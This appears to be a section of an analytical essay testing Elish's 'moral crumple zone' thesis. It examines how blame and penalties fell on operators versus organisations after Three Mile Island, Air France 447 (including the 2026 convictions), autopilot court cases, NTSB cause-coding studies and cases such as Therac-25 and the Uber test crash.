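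The most quotable sentence in the Kemeny Commission's report reinforced the verdict of operator error, which the report could have corrected. The commissioners wrote that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the major accident would have been a minor incident. Elish takes the sentence as a sign that even an inquiry alert to systemic causes emphasized human failure.

The sentence contrasts people with equipment, not operators with their managers. The commissioners called inappropriate operator action the major factor in turning the incident into a serious accident, but they explained that action by deficient training, unclear procedures, a badly designed control room and the failure to learn from earlier incidents. They held the utility, its suppliers and the NRC responsible for these shortcomings. Given these shortcomings, they considered an accident of the kind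 "eventually inevitable". Above all, they called for changes in the organisation and attitudes of the NRC and the industry.

Physics Today's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident* took its headline from the commission's phrase. The commissioners meant mainly problems in the system that builds, runs and regulates nuclear plants, but someone who saw only the headline would probably have thought of the plant's operators.

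The simple explanation of operator error persisted. In a 1999 television documentary quoted by Elish, the journalist Mike Gray said that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had not shut off the pumps. His account of the cause is fair, since the commission also thought that leaving the injection on would have prevented the damage, but it leaves out why trained people shut the pumps off.

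Elish's evidence for the public verdict consists of a few headlines, a sentence from an official report and a documentary. It shows that prominent accounts blamed the operators early and that some continued to do so for twenty years, but not what share of the coverage blamed them or how many people believed it. The utility and the NRC also drew a lot of public anger. In December 1979 President Jimmy Carter replaced Joseph Hendrie as the NRC's chairman over the accident, although Hendrie had not been at the controls. Hendrie stayed on as a commissioner.

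### The NRC's fine

The NRC's *Briefing on Proposed Enforcement Action Re TMI* (1979), the transcript of a closed meeting on 23 October, shows how the agency arrived at its penalty. Victor Stello, the head of inspection and enforcement, had proposed a fine of $32,000 to the commissioners the day before. He then looked for the most serious safety violation on his list, and the one that stood out was leaving the block valve open when a written procedure required closing it. He said the accident would not have occurred if the valve had been closed. Stello applied the full $5,000 for each day the violation had continued, which raised the total to $155,000.

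The NRC counted the penalty in days, so it fits the period before the accident much better than the two hours and 22 minutes of 28 March. During that earlier period, the drain pipe had been running hotter than the procedure allowed, and the plant had kept operating with the block valve open. The newspapers treated the open valve as something the operators had missed one morning, but the NRC fined the company for tolerating the problem. By tolerating it, the company had in effect taught the crew to discount a hot pipe, which was their worst mistake.

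The commissioners also asked whether the NRC shared the fault. Stello's general answer was that the agency had approved none of the actions for which he proposed to fine the company. But his review of the inspection records found that in December 1978 an inspector had watched tests of the emergency feedwater system and read the procedure for them without noticing that it was deficient. On two of the three dates when the feedwater valves had been a problem, an inspector was at the site but was mainly occupied with the other reactor, and on the third no inspector was there. Earlier inspections had also missed the hot drain pipe. Stello argued that an inspector who reads a procedure has not approved it, because inspections don't allow time for that sort of review. He may well be right, but he was defending his own agency, as its enforcement chief, in a closed meeting about the fine he proposed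 for the company.

Stello judged the company more cautiously than the headlines had judged the operators. Some workers had received excessive radiation doses while sampling the coolant. Stello said he could not in good conscience penalise the company for the overexposures themselves, because he doubted that better practice would have prevented them entirely. He also agreed to soften a charge that the company had failed to report an alarming radiation estimate, because the NRC had not taped its earliest calls with the plant and the inspectors' memories were hazy seven months later.

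Metropolitan Edison received formal notice of the violations on 25 October and replied on 5 December. The NRC answered that its belief that management controls were inadequate "has not changed", and imposed the fine on 23 January 1980. Three weeks later Arnold (1980), a senior vice president of the company, sent a cheque for the full $155,000.

The fine was small, though *TMI Chronology*, compiled by the local watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert, describes it as the most the law permitted. The GAO, Congress's auditing office, considered the legal limits too low to affect a nuclear utility, which would spend around $300,000 a day on replacement power while a plant was idle. The fine equalled about half a day of that spending. The owners may have been able to pass even this on to their customers. Before the fine was set, a Pennsylvania legislator asked whether the company could recover any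 penalty from them, and the NRC (1979) replied that the state would decide.

The NRC asked Congress to raise the limit on its fines to $100,000, according to *Task IV.A*, its plan for stricter enforcement. The largest fine it has imposed since then was $5.45 million, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #28*. The owner of Davis-Besse received it in 2005 for running the reactor for almost two years with a badly degraded vessel head.

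### Could the NRC have punished the operators?

The NRC fined only the company, but the commissioners had considered going further. At the October meeting, John Ahearne asked Stello about action against individuals. Stello had thought about it but kept it out of this penalty. He wanted the covering letter to leave the possibility open, as it did, because some people seemed to have told NRC investigators one thing and later interviewers another. He wanted to know what they had understood during the accident, whom they had told, and how far up the company the information had gone, since the answers might implicate more people.

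The law made some of those people much easier to penalise than others. The NRC could fine a licensed operator or revoke the licence. Its lawyers agreed that it could not impose a civil penalty on anyone without a licence, such as a manager who never worked the controls. In such cases it could only penalise the company or refer a possible crime to the Justice Department. Ahearne remarked that this was another advantage of requiring operators to hold licences.

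A fine might not have cost an operator anything, because no NRC rule prevented his employer from paying it, but losing his licence would have been a real penalty. In October 1979 the NRC therefore had a legal means of punishing Frederick or Faust personally, and almost none of punishing the executives who decided how to train them and when to shut the plant for repairs. It acted against the company instead. This is evidence against the view that the nearest operator takes the punishment as well as the blame, because the NRC did not punish the operators even though the law made it easier to punish them than the executives.

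Stello's interest in who had told what to whom suggests why the agency held back from disciplining the operators. As it learned more about the morning of the accident, it asked more about matters beyond the control panel. It had also just concluded that the plant's management was inadequate, and disciplining the operators for following their training would have been hard to reconcile with that finding.

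### The lawsuits and the leak tests

General Public Utilities, the parent company, sued Babcock & Wilcox, arguing that the manufacturer had learned of the danger from events at Davis-Besse and had failed to warn its customers. Babcock & Wilcox answered that the plant's operators had caused the accident by ignoring their procedures. The case went to trial in late 1982. The companies settled in January 1983, with the manufacturer offering rebates on future services, so no court ruled on which of them was at fault.

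Perrow expected owners to favour operator error as an explanation, but when General Public Utilities sued its reactor supplier, it had reason to argue that its operators had been badly informed. The supplier then had an interest in emphasising the operators' mistakes. Similarly, an armed force that blames its software supplier for a mistaken strike would have reason to defend its own officers, while the supplier would have reason to blame whoever approved the target.

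General Public Utilities also sought damages from the federal government because the NRC had not passed on the warning from Davis-Besse. The Kemeny Commission had reserved its most severe criticism for the NRC, but an appeals court rejected the claim in 1984, holding that the law protects an agency's discretionary decisions of this kind from such claims.

Metropolitan Edison's only criminal conviction concerned events before the accident. NRC rules required the plant to measure how much coolant was escaping from unknown leaks and to shut down if the rate was too high. In the months before March 1979, staff manipulated the tests or threw away bad results, as a former control-room operator, Harold Hartman, later disclosed. A federal grand jury indicted the company, which pleaded guilty to one charge and no contest to several others in February 1984.

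The conviction bears on how the control room worked, though it did not establish that anyone committed a crime during the accident on 28 March. Operators had carried out the false tests, so they were not simply innocent parties in a badly managed plant. But they did so in an organisation that wanted the reactor kept running, and that organisation was the defendant. People who had become used to explaining away leaks were also ill-prepared to recognise one.

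### Blame without punishment

Three Mile Island supports Elish on public blame. Headlines singled out the operators first, and the phrase "human error" remained in use after two inquiries had explained the error at length. Official penalties followed a different pattern. The NRC fined the utility, the manufacturer settled, a court convicted the utility over the leak tests, and Carter demoted the NRC's chairman. If the four men were a moral crumple zone, blaming them protected the technology's reputation for a while but did not shield the company from sanctions, though these were light.

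The punishments differed from what the press coverage would have suggested. The coverage appeared within two weeks, before investigators had traced the memos or examined the training. The NRC proposed its fine after seven months and the two companies settled after almost four years, by which time officials and lawyers had evidence that reporters lacked in April 1979. The rules on whom institutions could penalise also had little to do with who was most to blame. The NRC could not penalise a manager who had no licence, and the rules protected the NRC itself from the utility's claim.

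Three Mile Island is weaker evidence about what happens to operators after a disaster that kills people. No deaths were directly attributed to the accident, so no bereaved families asked for a trial and no prosecutor had to decide whether Frederick's actions at the injection controls amounted to manslaughter.

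## Air France 447 from the crash to the 2026 convictions

The crash of Air France 447 killed all 228 people aboard. Because the pilots had died, the defendants in the criminal case were their employer, Air France, and the aircraft's manufacturer, Airbus. Both companies blamed pilot error. A court acquitted them in 2023, but in May 2026, almost 17 years after the crash, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both of involuntary manslaughter. The companies have announced a further appeal.

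### Four minutes and 23 seconds

At about 2 a.m. Universal Time, the captain, who was 58 and had almost 11,000 flying hours, left the cockpit to rest. Two co-pilots remained at the controls. The one flying, in the right-hand seat, was 32 and had 807 hours on the Airbus A330. The other, monitoring the instruments, was 37 and had 4,479 hours on it. The *Final Report* (2012) by France's accident bureau, the BEA, uses the flight recorders to reconstruct what followed.

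An A330 calculates its airspeed using three pitot probes, heated tubes on the fuselage that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. At ten past two, ice crystals probably blocked the probes, and the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot needs consistent airspeed readings, so it disconnected with a loud alarm, and the automatic thrust control disconnected too.

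The flight computers also changed their control law, the rules by which they turn a pilot's stick movements into movements of the aircraft's control surfaces. An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, becomes too steep. The wing then loses much of its lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. Under "normal law", the computers keep the angle below that point even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. Under "alternate law", which now applied, the aircraft can stall, and the pilot gets only a warning, a synthetic voice repeating "stall" followed by a noise like a cricket.

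At that moment the aircraft needed only moderate corrections, mostly to keep its wings level. The pilot flying moved his stick from side to side almost as far as it would go and also pulled the nose up. Within seconds the aircraft was climbing steeply, at up to 7,000 feet a minute, and losing speed. The stall warning sounded briefly. His colleague called out "we've lost the speeds", read some of the messages on the central screen, then noticed the climb and told him several times to go down. The pilot flying lowered the nose a little, but the aircraft kept climbing.

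The stall warning came on again 46 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilot flying applied full thrust and kept pulling back. About 15 seconds into the warning, all three displayed speeds agreed again, at 185 knots. The blockage that began the accident had cleared, but the aircraft was close to its highest point, about 38,000 feet, and would soon start to fall.

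The monitoring pilot could not easily tell what his colleague was doing with the stick, because each pilot on an Airbus has a small side-stick by the outer wall of the cockpit, and moving one does not move the other. It was dark and they were in cloud, so he could not judge by the horizon either. He took over the controls briefly, but the pilot flying took them back almost at once without announcing it. Later both men moved their sticks at the same time.

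The captain came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection, just as the stall warning stopped. By then the aircraft was dropping at about 10,000 feet a minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. The warning had stopped because the computers discard angle-of-attack readings when the measured airspeed is below 60 knots, a rule meant to prevent false alarms. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. At least twice, he responded by pulling back, which silenced it.

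That perverse logic made the captain's task much harder, but it did not cause the stall. The warning had worked properly for almost a minute beforehand, and the BEA thought it was probably too late to recover by the time he returned. None of the three pilots had identified the stall when the aircraft hit the sea with its nose still 16 degrees up.

### The crew's errors and the reasons for them

The BEA criticised the crew without blaming them, because its job is to improve safety, not to apportion fault. Nearly every finding about the pilots has a counterpart about the sensors, the training or the cockpit.

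| Event | Finding about the crew | Finding about sensors, training or design |
|---|---|---|
| Ice blocks the probes | The crew never discussed this risk | Airlines knew of similar incidents; Air France had begun replacing this model of probe two days earlier |
| Speeds disappear | Neither co-pilot called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed | No message told them that the measured speeds disagreed; in the simulator they had practised a version with no flood of other messages |
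| The aircraft climbs | The pilot flying made abrupt, excessive inputs and kept the nose up | Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude |
| The climb continues | The monitoring pilot noticed late and gave imprecise instructions | One pilot cannot easily see the other's stick inputs |
| The stall warning sounds | Nobody mentioned it or responded correctly | No visual signal confirmed it; guidance bars on the display reappeared and called for a nose-up attitude |
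| The captain rests | He left no instructions for the stormy zone ahead | Regulations required no teamwork training for a crew of two co-pilots |

The pilot flying may have believed that he was going too fast. The central screen showed a maximum speed but no minimum, and pilots learned that shaking could be a sign of flying too fast, although on the A330 it occurs only near a stall. He cut the thrust at one point and tried to extend the speedbrakes, which would make sense if the aircraft were flying too fast. He may also have thought that an Airbus could not stall, which is true only under normal law.

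The BEA compared this crew with others that had lost their airspeed readings in cruise, which is close to the test of asking what other trained people would have done. None of the other crews had carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed, and almost all of those that heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. The crew of Air France 447 behaved like their peers on both points, so the fault lay largely in the training and the cockpit design.

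The pilot flying had a better excuse for misunderstanding the failure than for making the aircraft climb. In the earlier incidents that Airbus, Air France and the regulators knew of, the crews had not strayed far from their flight path. The BEA thought that surprise could explain his first sharp pull on the stick, but it could offer only hypotheses for why he kept pulling. Most of the earlier crews flew in different weather and with different distractions, so the comparison is imperfect, but it still counts against him.

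### How certification counted the pilots as a safeguard

Most of the equipment worked as its designers intended. The probes exceeded the certification standards, but those standards did not represent real conditions at high altitude. The autopilot disconnected when it lost reliable airspeed readings, and the computers detected the problem and changed control law. The control surfaces followed the pilots' inputs throughout.

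To certify an aircraft, a manufacturer classifies possible failures by severity and may count the crew's response as part of the protection. Airbus rated the loss of airspeed readings "major", one grade below "hazardous", because it assumed pilots would steady the aircraft, recognise the failure and apply the written procedure.

The BEA's findings add detail to Elish's point that an autopilot can officially count as working correctly even when the handover to the pilot fails. Certification assumes an ordinary crew with appropriate training, but the BEA found no method for establishing whether a training programme was appropriate. The officials who evaluated A330 training during certification did not call for any training specific to this failure, and their evaluation was not binding.

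The safety model also assumed that flying the aircraft and diagnosing the fault were separate skills, but a surprised crew could lose both at once. The BEA concluded that the assumptions behind the "major" rating did not hold in the accident. Engineers would have seen a design problem if a backup pump failed whenever the main pump did, but the certification system had no comparable test for pilots serving as the backup.

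American law reinforces this tendency. The federal rule 14 CFR 91.3, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (eCFR), makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the "final authority" on its operation. In an emergency, the pilot may break other flight rules as far as necessary. Giving the pilot both responsibility and power is fair when the pilot has the information to use that power. The rule does not establish that the captain caused an accident or deserves punishment for it. Separate rules for airlines, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), make the captain responsible for the safety of everyone aboard but the airline responsible for operational control.

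Air France 447 shows how little naming one person as commander can explain, though none of these rules governed a French-registered aircraft over the Atlantic. The captain was resting during the crucial first 90 seconds of the emergency. He had implicitly chosen the less experienced co-pilot as his deputy, but the other co-pilot, who also held a managerial post at the airline, soon began to take the lead, although nobody had formally handed over command.

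### How the evidence reached the public

In the Air France 447 investigation, evidence about the equipment emerged before evidence about the pilots, whereas at Three Mile Island the operators' mistakes were known within days, long before the manufacturer's failings. Search teams recovered the flight recorders only in May 2011, 23 months after the crash. Until then, investigators had floating wreckage and fault messages the aircraft had sent automatically, some of which pointed to the probes. Their recommendations in December 2009 dealt partly with certification standards for such equipment. Only the recorders could show how the pilots had flown, and within three months of their recovery the BEA was recommending better training in manual handling and stall recovery.

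Elish saw the press coverage as a second case of operators getting the blame. The trade press was more even-handed. On the day the final report came out, AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quoted the BEA on both the icing of the probes and the "inappropriate control inputs". AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* noted that the crew said nothing about the stall warning and that Airbus and Air France had known of shortcomings in the probes. But specialist outlets write for people who fly aircraft, so they are a poor guide to what the general public read.

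The BEA had also made it easy for reporters to concentrate on the pilots. It summarised the accident as a succession of six events, five of which were things the crew did or failed to do, and put the explanations, including the lack of training and the missing display, in a separate list. A journalist could quote only the first list accurately and still give readers a story about bad pilots.

### From dismissal to acquittal

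Investigating judges, who decide whether a case should go to trial, dismissed the charges against Air France and Airbus in August 2019. A chamber of the Paris Court of Appeal reversed that decision in May 2021 and sent both companies to trial (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

The trial court acquitted Airbus and Air France on 17 April 2023. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), the judges found that the companies had committed acts of "imprudence" but saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident. Criminal negligence requires both fault and causation. If an airline trained its pilots badly and they then crashed, the court can convict the airline only if it is sure that the bad training contributed.

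The pilots' behaviour made that hard to establish. They had ignored a stall warning for 54 seconds, so a defence lawyer could reasonably ask whether another training session or message on a screen would have changed anything. The worse the pilots appeared to have performed, the more doubtful it became that better preparation would have saved them. But the companies were accused of preparing the pilots poorly, so they could benefit from doubt that their own omissions had helped to create.

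The prosecutors had asked for the acquittal. According to France 24's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026), they still appealed it ten days later so that the case could use "the full potential of the legal appeals procedure". By the end of the appeal trial, which ran from September to November 2025, they had turned against the companies. The prosecutor Rodolphe Juy-Birmann said the companies had offered "not a single word of sincere comfort" in all those years and called their conduct indecent. This criticism concerned their treatment of the families, which is a separate question from whether they caused the crash.

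### The convictions of May 2026

On 21 May 2026 the appeal court found both companies guilty. It held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026), and fined each of them €225,000, the maximum for a company. Together, the fines come to less than €2,000 for each person who died. The companies must also pay the costs of the proceedings.

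The court set out its reasons in a list of faults, Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026). Four concern Airbus:

- It had not programmed the central screen to show a simple message explaining the failure, even after the first incidents in which all three probes had been affected.
- It had not introduced a stall-recovery procedure that would have helped the crew to react correctly.
- It had kept the failure's rating at "major". A higher rating would have allowed the grounding of the aircraft, and the lower one deprived the European regulator of a reason to order changes in procedures and training.
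- It had delayed warning airlines about a danger that it had the means to tell them about.

The other two concern Air France. The airline had not trained its pilots adequately for iced probes, and it had made poor use of reports from its own crews, who had repeatedly encountered the problem in 2008 and 2009.

The appeal court held that each fault had contributed in an "indirect but certain" way to the situation that made the deaths possible. The defence had argued that the pilots' errors broke the chain of causation between the companies and the crash. The court wrote that it "in no way" shared this analysis and that the case file did not support it. In its view, the pilots had failed to react properly partly because they lacked information and training. Their errors therefore could not easily excuse the companies, which had made those errors more likely.

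Part of the court's reasoning is hard to reconcile with the BEA's account. To support its finding on stall recovery, the court cited experts who thought the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet. The aircraft was at roughly that altitude when the captain returned, and the BEA considered recovery very unlikely by then. If the BEA was right, a better procedure could have helped only in the first minute and a half, before the stall became so deep, though that would still have been enough time for a crew that knew what to do.

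The two official accounts also differ in emphasis about what Airbus told others. The BEA found that the manufacturer, the airline and the regulators had exchanged a great deal of technical information about iced probes, but had treated the written procedure as adequate protection without noticing that crews were not using it. The court cited wrongful silences and delay. Both accounts can be right if the information reached engineers and officials but did not reach pilots in a usable form. The warnings from Davis-Besse had been lost in much the same way.

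The verdict's phrase "solely and entirely responsible" makes better sense as a statement about legal responsibility than about causation. A fault that contributed indirectly cannot be the only cause, and the pilots' inputs plainly helped to bring the aircraft down, but the court placed the whole criminal liability on the two companies.

### The companies' objections and the next appeal

In a statement on the day of the verdict, Airbus (2026) objected that the decision contradicted the 2019 dismissal and the public prosecutor's earlier submissions. Air France pointed out that judges had already ruled out its criminal liability twice. The disagreement shows that the causal question was difficult, but not that the earlier answer was right, since appeals exist to let another court reconsider.

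At the trial, Pascal Weil, who represented Air France, said that the airline could have provided high-altitude training but "sincerely believed it was unnecessary". Sincerity is a much better defence against a charge of recklessness than against one of negligence. The airline's crews had been reporting the problem for months, so the court could ask why the airline believed this.

Relatives welcomed the judgment. "Justice has absolutely been done," said Daniele Lamy, who lost her son in the crash and heads the victims' association, in Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). The French pilots' union, SNPL, which had joined the case as a civil party, said in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026) that it had always been unacceptable to hold the pilots alone responsible. The union has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it also spoke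 in court for the dead pilots.

Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court. According to Airways, the court examines whether judges applied the law correctly and does not retry the facts. The companies would therefore have a better chance of challenging the appeal court's reasoning on causation than its findings about training or the probes. The Court of Cassation had not announced a ruling by early December 2026, so the convictions are not final.

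### What the reversal does to the claim about operators

Elish published her argument in 2019, seven years before the convictions. Those convictions count against any prediction that operators always get the official blame, because the court considered the pilots' errors at length and convicted the organisations behind them. Her claim about public perception is harder to test. Readers in 2012 learned what the pilots had done wrong, and many probably never heard about the judgment 14 years later.

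The 2023 acquittal also fits the idea of a moral crumple zone better than the final result does. The judges thought the manufacturer and the airline had been careless, but the pilots' conduct came between that carelessness and the deaths. Until the acquittal was overturned, the pilots' mistakes protected both companies from conviction.

The case also does not establish that a surviving pilot would have escaped punishment, because he would have been easier to convict than the managers who decided on his training. Under Article 121-3 of the French penal code, ordinary negligence is enough to convict an individual who directly caused a death, but an individual who contributed indirectly can be convicted only for a deliberate or particularly serious fault. This higher threshold does not apply to companies. No executives faced charges, which disappointed some of the families.

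This difference matters for air strikes because a targeting officer normally survives a mistaken strike. Prosecutors would have a living person to charge, one whose approval was close to the deaths in the chain of events. The families of the Air France 447 victims also had advantages that the victims of a strike may lack. The recorders preserved the crew's words and actions, the BEA published its analysis, and an independent court could examine two private companies.

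In a similar French case, a Paris court convicted the Spanish airline Swiftair of involuntary manslaughter on 28 September 2026 over the July 2014 crash of an Air Algérie flight in the Sahel, according to France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026). All 116 people aboard had died. The fine was again €225,000. French courts have thus convicted a company over a crash twice in one year, but in both cases the pilots were dead and the families had waited more than a decade.

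## How often blame stays with the operator in other automation accidents

Elish chose Three Mile Island and Air France 447 to illustrate the moral crumple zone, so the two cases cannot show how common it is. Court rulings on autopilots and counts of the causes named in official accident reports give broader evidence, but it is mixed. American courts have seldom held autopilot makers liable, which fits Elish's argument. However, the US National Transportation Safety Board has cited organisations more often than operators, which is hard to square with the argument.

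### Autopilots in court

Elish and Hwang (2015), in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, traced how American courts treated autopilots after they became standard in the 1950s. The courts mostly held the pilot and the airline responsible for crashes, rather than the autopilot's designers, even though newspapers had presented the devices almost as replacements for the crew. When a military aircraft crossed the Atlantic in 1947 on instructions punched into cards, *Time* wrote of "an invisible crew" at the controls.

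In 1962 a federal court decided a lawsuit over an airliner that had flown into a mountain. The plaintiff argued that the crew had switched off the autopilot without noticing because its maker, Bendix, had put no guard on the switch. Bendix won because its manual warned that someone might operate the switch by accident, although the warning gave the crew no physical protection.

Courts also blamed pilots for leaving the autopilot off. In a 1975 case, a small plane crashed in the turbulent wake of a jet airliner, and the court blamed the pilot for not using an autopilot that would have corrected for the turbulence. Another court reached a similar result in 1981 after a pilot flew into cloud without using his autopilot. In a 1969 driving case, Milton Packin appealed against a New Jersey speeding ticket, arguing that the cruise control had been driving. The court replied that a motorist could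 not escape his duty by "delegating a task he normally would perform to a mechanical device".

Manufacturers have lost when the evidence survived. A federal appeals court upheld a jury's verdict against the aircraft manufacturer Piper because the plaintiffs could show that the autopilot had been on and had malfunctioned as it disengaged. Such proof is rare, because a crash destroys most of the evidence and it is harder to tell how an electronic part failed than a mechanical one. Two aviation lawyers told Elish and Hwang that plaintiffs now hardly ever win against an autopilot manufacturer.

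Even the standard for a safe takeover rests on little evidence. Federal guidance for small aircraft assumes that a pilot who has noticed an autopilot fault will start correcting it within three seconds in cruise, or one second on approach. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies supporting those figures.

These rulings are good evidence that makers usually escape liability, but weaker evidence that pilots are held liable, because the defendant was typically an airline. In a 1968 case, an autopilot fault caused a sudden manoeuvre that injured a passenger, the day after a part of the autopilot had been replaced. The jury sided with American Airlines, but an appeal court reversed the verdict and required the airline to prove that the cause was unknown and unpreventable. Elish and Hwang treat the airline as an extension of the pilot, but an employer that pays for the faults of a machine it chose to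 use is not a crumple zone in Elish's sense. They also discuss selected rulings without counting cases, and cases that settle produce no ruling.

### What accident reports count as causes

Writers on aviation safety often repeat that human error accounts for 70 to 80% of accidents, as *Internal and external risk factors analysis on pilot precondition in Indonesia* does. Elish and Hwang cite official American figures in which human error accounts for more than 85% of road accidents and more than 80% of accidents at sea.

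Holloway and Johnson, in *On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents*, tested whether investigators really attributed so much to individuals. They extracted the passages on probable causes and contributing factors from 114 full reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) adopted between 1996 and 2004. Each then independently split the passages into separate causes and sorted them into categories. Afterwards they merged the categories into individuals, organisations (companies and regulators), equipment and a small remainder. The ranges below show where their results differed.

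| Transport | Reports | Individuals, share of causes | Organisations, share of causes | Reports citing individuals | Reports citing organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 30 | 42–43% | 44–47% | 70–73% | 63% |
| Rail | 28 | 30–36% | 48–54% | 61–75% | 82–93% |
| Highway | 21 | 31–36% | 42–44% | 76% | 76–81% |
| Marine | 16 | 24–29% | 51–54% | 56–63% | 88–94% |
| Pipeline | 11 | 9–21% | 68–71% | 27–36% | 91% |
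| Hazardous materials | 8 | 14% | 67–71% | 38% | 88–100% |
| All | 114 | 31–32% | 49–50% | 59–67% | 77–83% |

Depending on the coder, Holloway and Johnson found only 15 or 16 reports that cited an individual and no organisation, against 33 or 40 that cited an organisation and no individual. If investigators had stopped once they had someone to blame, many reports would have cited only an individual. Holloway and Johnson had also biased their method against their own conclusion by assigning doubtful causes to human error and counting bad maintenance as an individual's failure.

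Aviation, the source of one of Elish's two main cases, is the exception. More of its reports cited individuals than organisations, and nine of the 30 cited an individual but no organisation. The gap is small, but critics of accident investigation were closer to being right about aviation, the industry they discussed most, than about the others.

Other coding schemes give different results. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System came from military aviation. When researchers applied it to US airline and commuter accidents, they attributed most causal factors to the aircrew and the environment, and far fewer to supervisors and organisations.

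None of these figures measures blame directly, and American law keeps the NTSB's conclusions about cause out of lawsuits for damages.

### Where the questions stop

The same set of reports can yield a high or a low figure for human error, depending on how it is counted. In the 21 highway reports, human error made up about a third of all the causes but appeared in about 70% of the reports. If an accident was caused by a driver's carelessness and four failures by his employer, human error is only one-fifth of the causes, but the whole accident counts as a human-error accident on the second measure.

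How often blame stays with the operator also depends on how far the investigator goes. In June 2002 a bus left the road near Victor, New York, because its driver had fallen asleep. An inquiry that stopped there would have found a single cause, human error. The NTSB also cited a second driver for doing nothing to stop his exhausted colleague, poor oversight by both the bus company and its parent company, and the lack of passenger restraints. In the published coding of that report, two of the five causes are human error.

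*Unreliable numbers*, a paper on errors caused by bad design, observes that the search for causes has to stop somewhere and typically stops at the operator. *The Need to Understand Why Things Go Wrong* gives a psychological reason for this, borrowing Nietzsche's idea that people settle for the first explanation that puts the unknown in familiar terms. Operator errors such as falling asleep or pressing the wrong button are familiar to everyone, unlike certification files, which few people have seen.

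Even careful readers can disagree about whether a sentence blames the operator. In Arkansas in 2001, a truck with badly maintained brakes failed to stop at a sign and hit a school bus. The NTSB's report referred to "the truckdriver's inability to stop". One coder counted that as the driver's error, while the other saw only the maintenance and the inadequate inspection of the brakes as causes.

The two researchers also coded 27 Canadian reports for *'Systemic Failures' and 'Human Error' in Canadian TSB Aviation Reports*. Canada's investigators do not separate primary causes from contributory factors, so the researchers did it themselves. One judged 56% of the primary causes to be human error and the other 75%, but both put it below 30% of the contributory factors. Company management made up about 1% of primary causes and 27% of contributory factors. Both researchers tended to treat the pilot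 as the cause and the managers as background, even though they were studying this habit.

National differences partly reflect the kinds of aircraft people fly. In *A Longitudinal Analysis of the Causal Factors in Major Maritime Accidents*, Johnson and Holloway report that organisational factors made up 48% of the causes and contributory factors in 26 US aviation reports but only 22% in the Canadian ones. They note that many of the Canadian cases involved private pilots in small aircraft, where one person does nearly everything and there may be no company to criticise. In the US, the share of operator error fell between 1976–84 and 1996–2004, and preliminary results suggested that it rose again in 2004–06. AeroSafety World's *The Organizational Accident. Or Not* (2017) describes a general shift in aviation from citing pilot error towards citing causes further upstream, though the Canadian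 reports showed no such trend between 1996 and 2002.

In health care, blame seems to stay with the person nearest the harm more often. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* classified the contributing factors identified in 300 investigations. Of these classifications, 47% were at the level of individual people, and 23% of the investigations identified no contributing factor. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* adds that it is not uncommon for hospital analyses to stop at human error without looking for its causes. Hospitals often investigate their own incidents, which gives them an interest in protecting themselves that the NTSB does not have when it investigates a bus company or airline. An armed force that reviews its own strike has the same interest as the hospital.

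### Four accidents compared

These counts cover causes, so they leave open who takes the public blame and who pays. Four well-known cases give more detail on both.

| Case | First party blamed | Official finding | Who faced charges or paid | How blame moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 radiation machine, 1985–87 | Nobody clearly; the manufacturer denied that overdoses were possible | US regulators declared the machine defective | The manufacturer settled lawsuits | To the manufacturer, about a year after the first overdose |
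| Uber test car, Tempe, 2018 | Uber | The driver's distraction, with Uber's weak safety culture contributing | The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment; Uber settled with relatives and faced no charge | Down to the driver, within days |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | The pilots and the first airline's maintenance | Flight-control design and certification; in the first crash also maintenance and crew | Boeing paid heavily; a jury acquitted one employee; a judge dismissed the charge against the company | To Boeing, mostly after the second crash, less than five months later |
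| Tesla on Autopilot, Florida, 2019 | The driver | A jury put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla | The driver settled; the jury awarded about $243 million against Tesla | Partly to Tesla, after six years |

The Therac-25 gave six patients massive radiation overdoses, and several of them died. In the Texas cases, the software could fire the beam at the wrong setting if the technician corrected an entry quickly. An inquiry that looked no further than the technician's typing could have called this operator error. But two patients at one hospital in Tyler received overdoses within a month, and the hospital's physicist worked with the technician until they could reproduce the fault. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, could then no longer deny that the machine had this fault. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as one in which overconfidence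 in the design, and poor risk assessment by operators and regulators, led people to discount the incidents.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car under computer control struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019) recounts that the first headlines focused on Uber, but within days coverage had shifted to the distraction of the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. Video from inside the car showed her looking down, and police concluded that her phone had been streaming a television programme.

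The NTSB found that the software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving, and had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. The board still gave the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. This is the same split between operator and organisation that the coders of the Canadian reports made.

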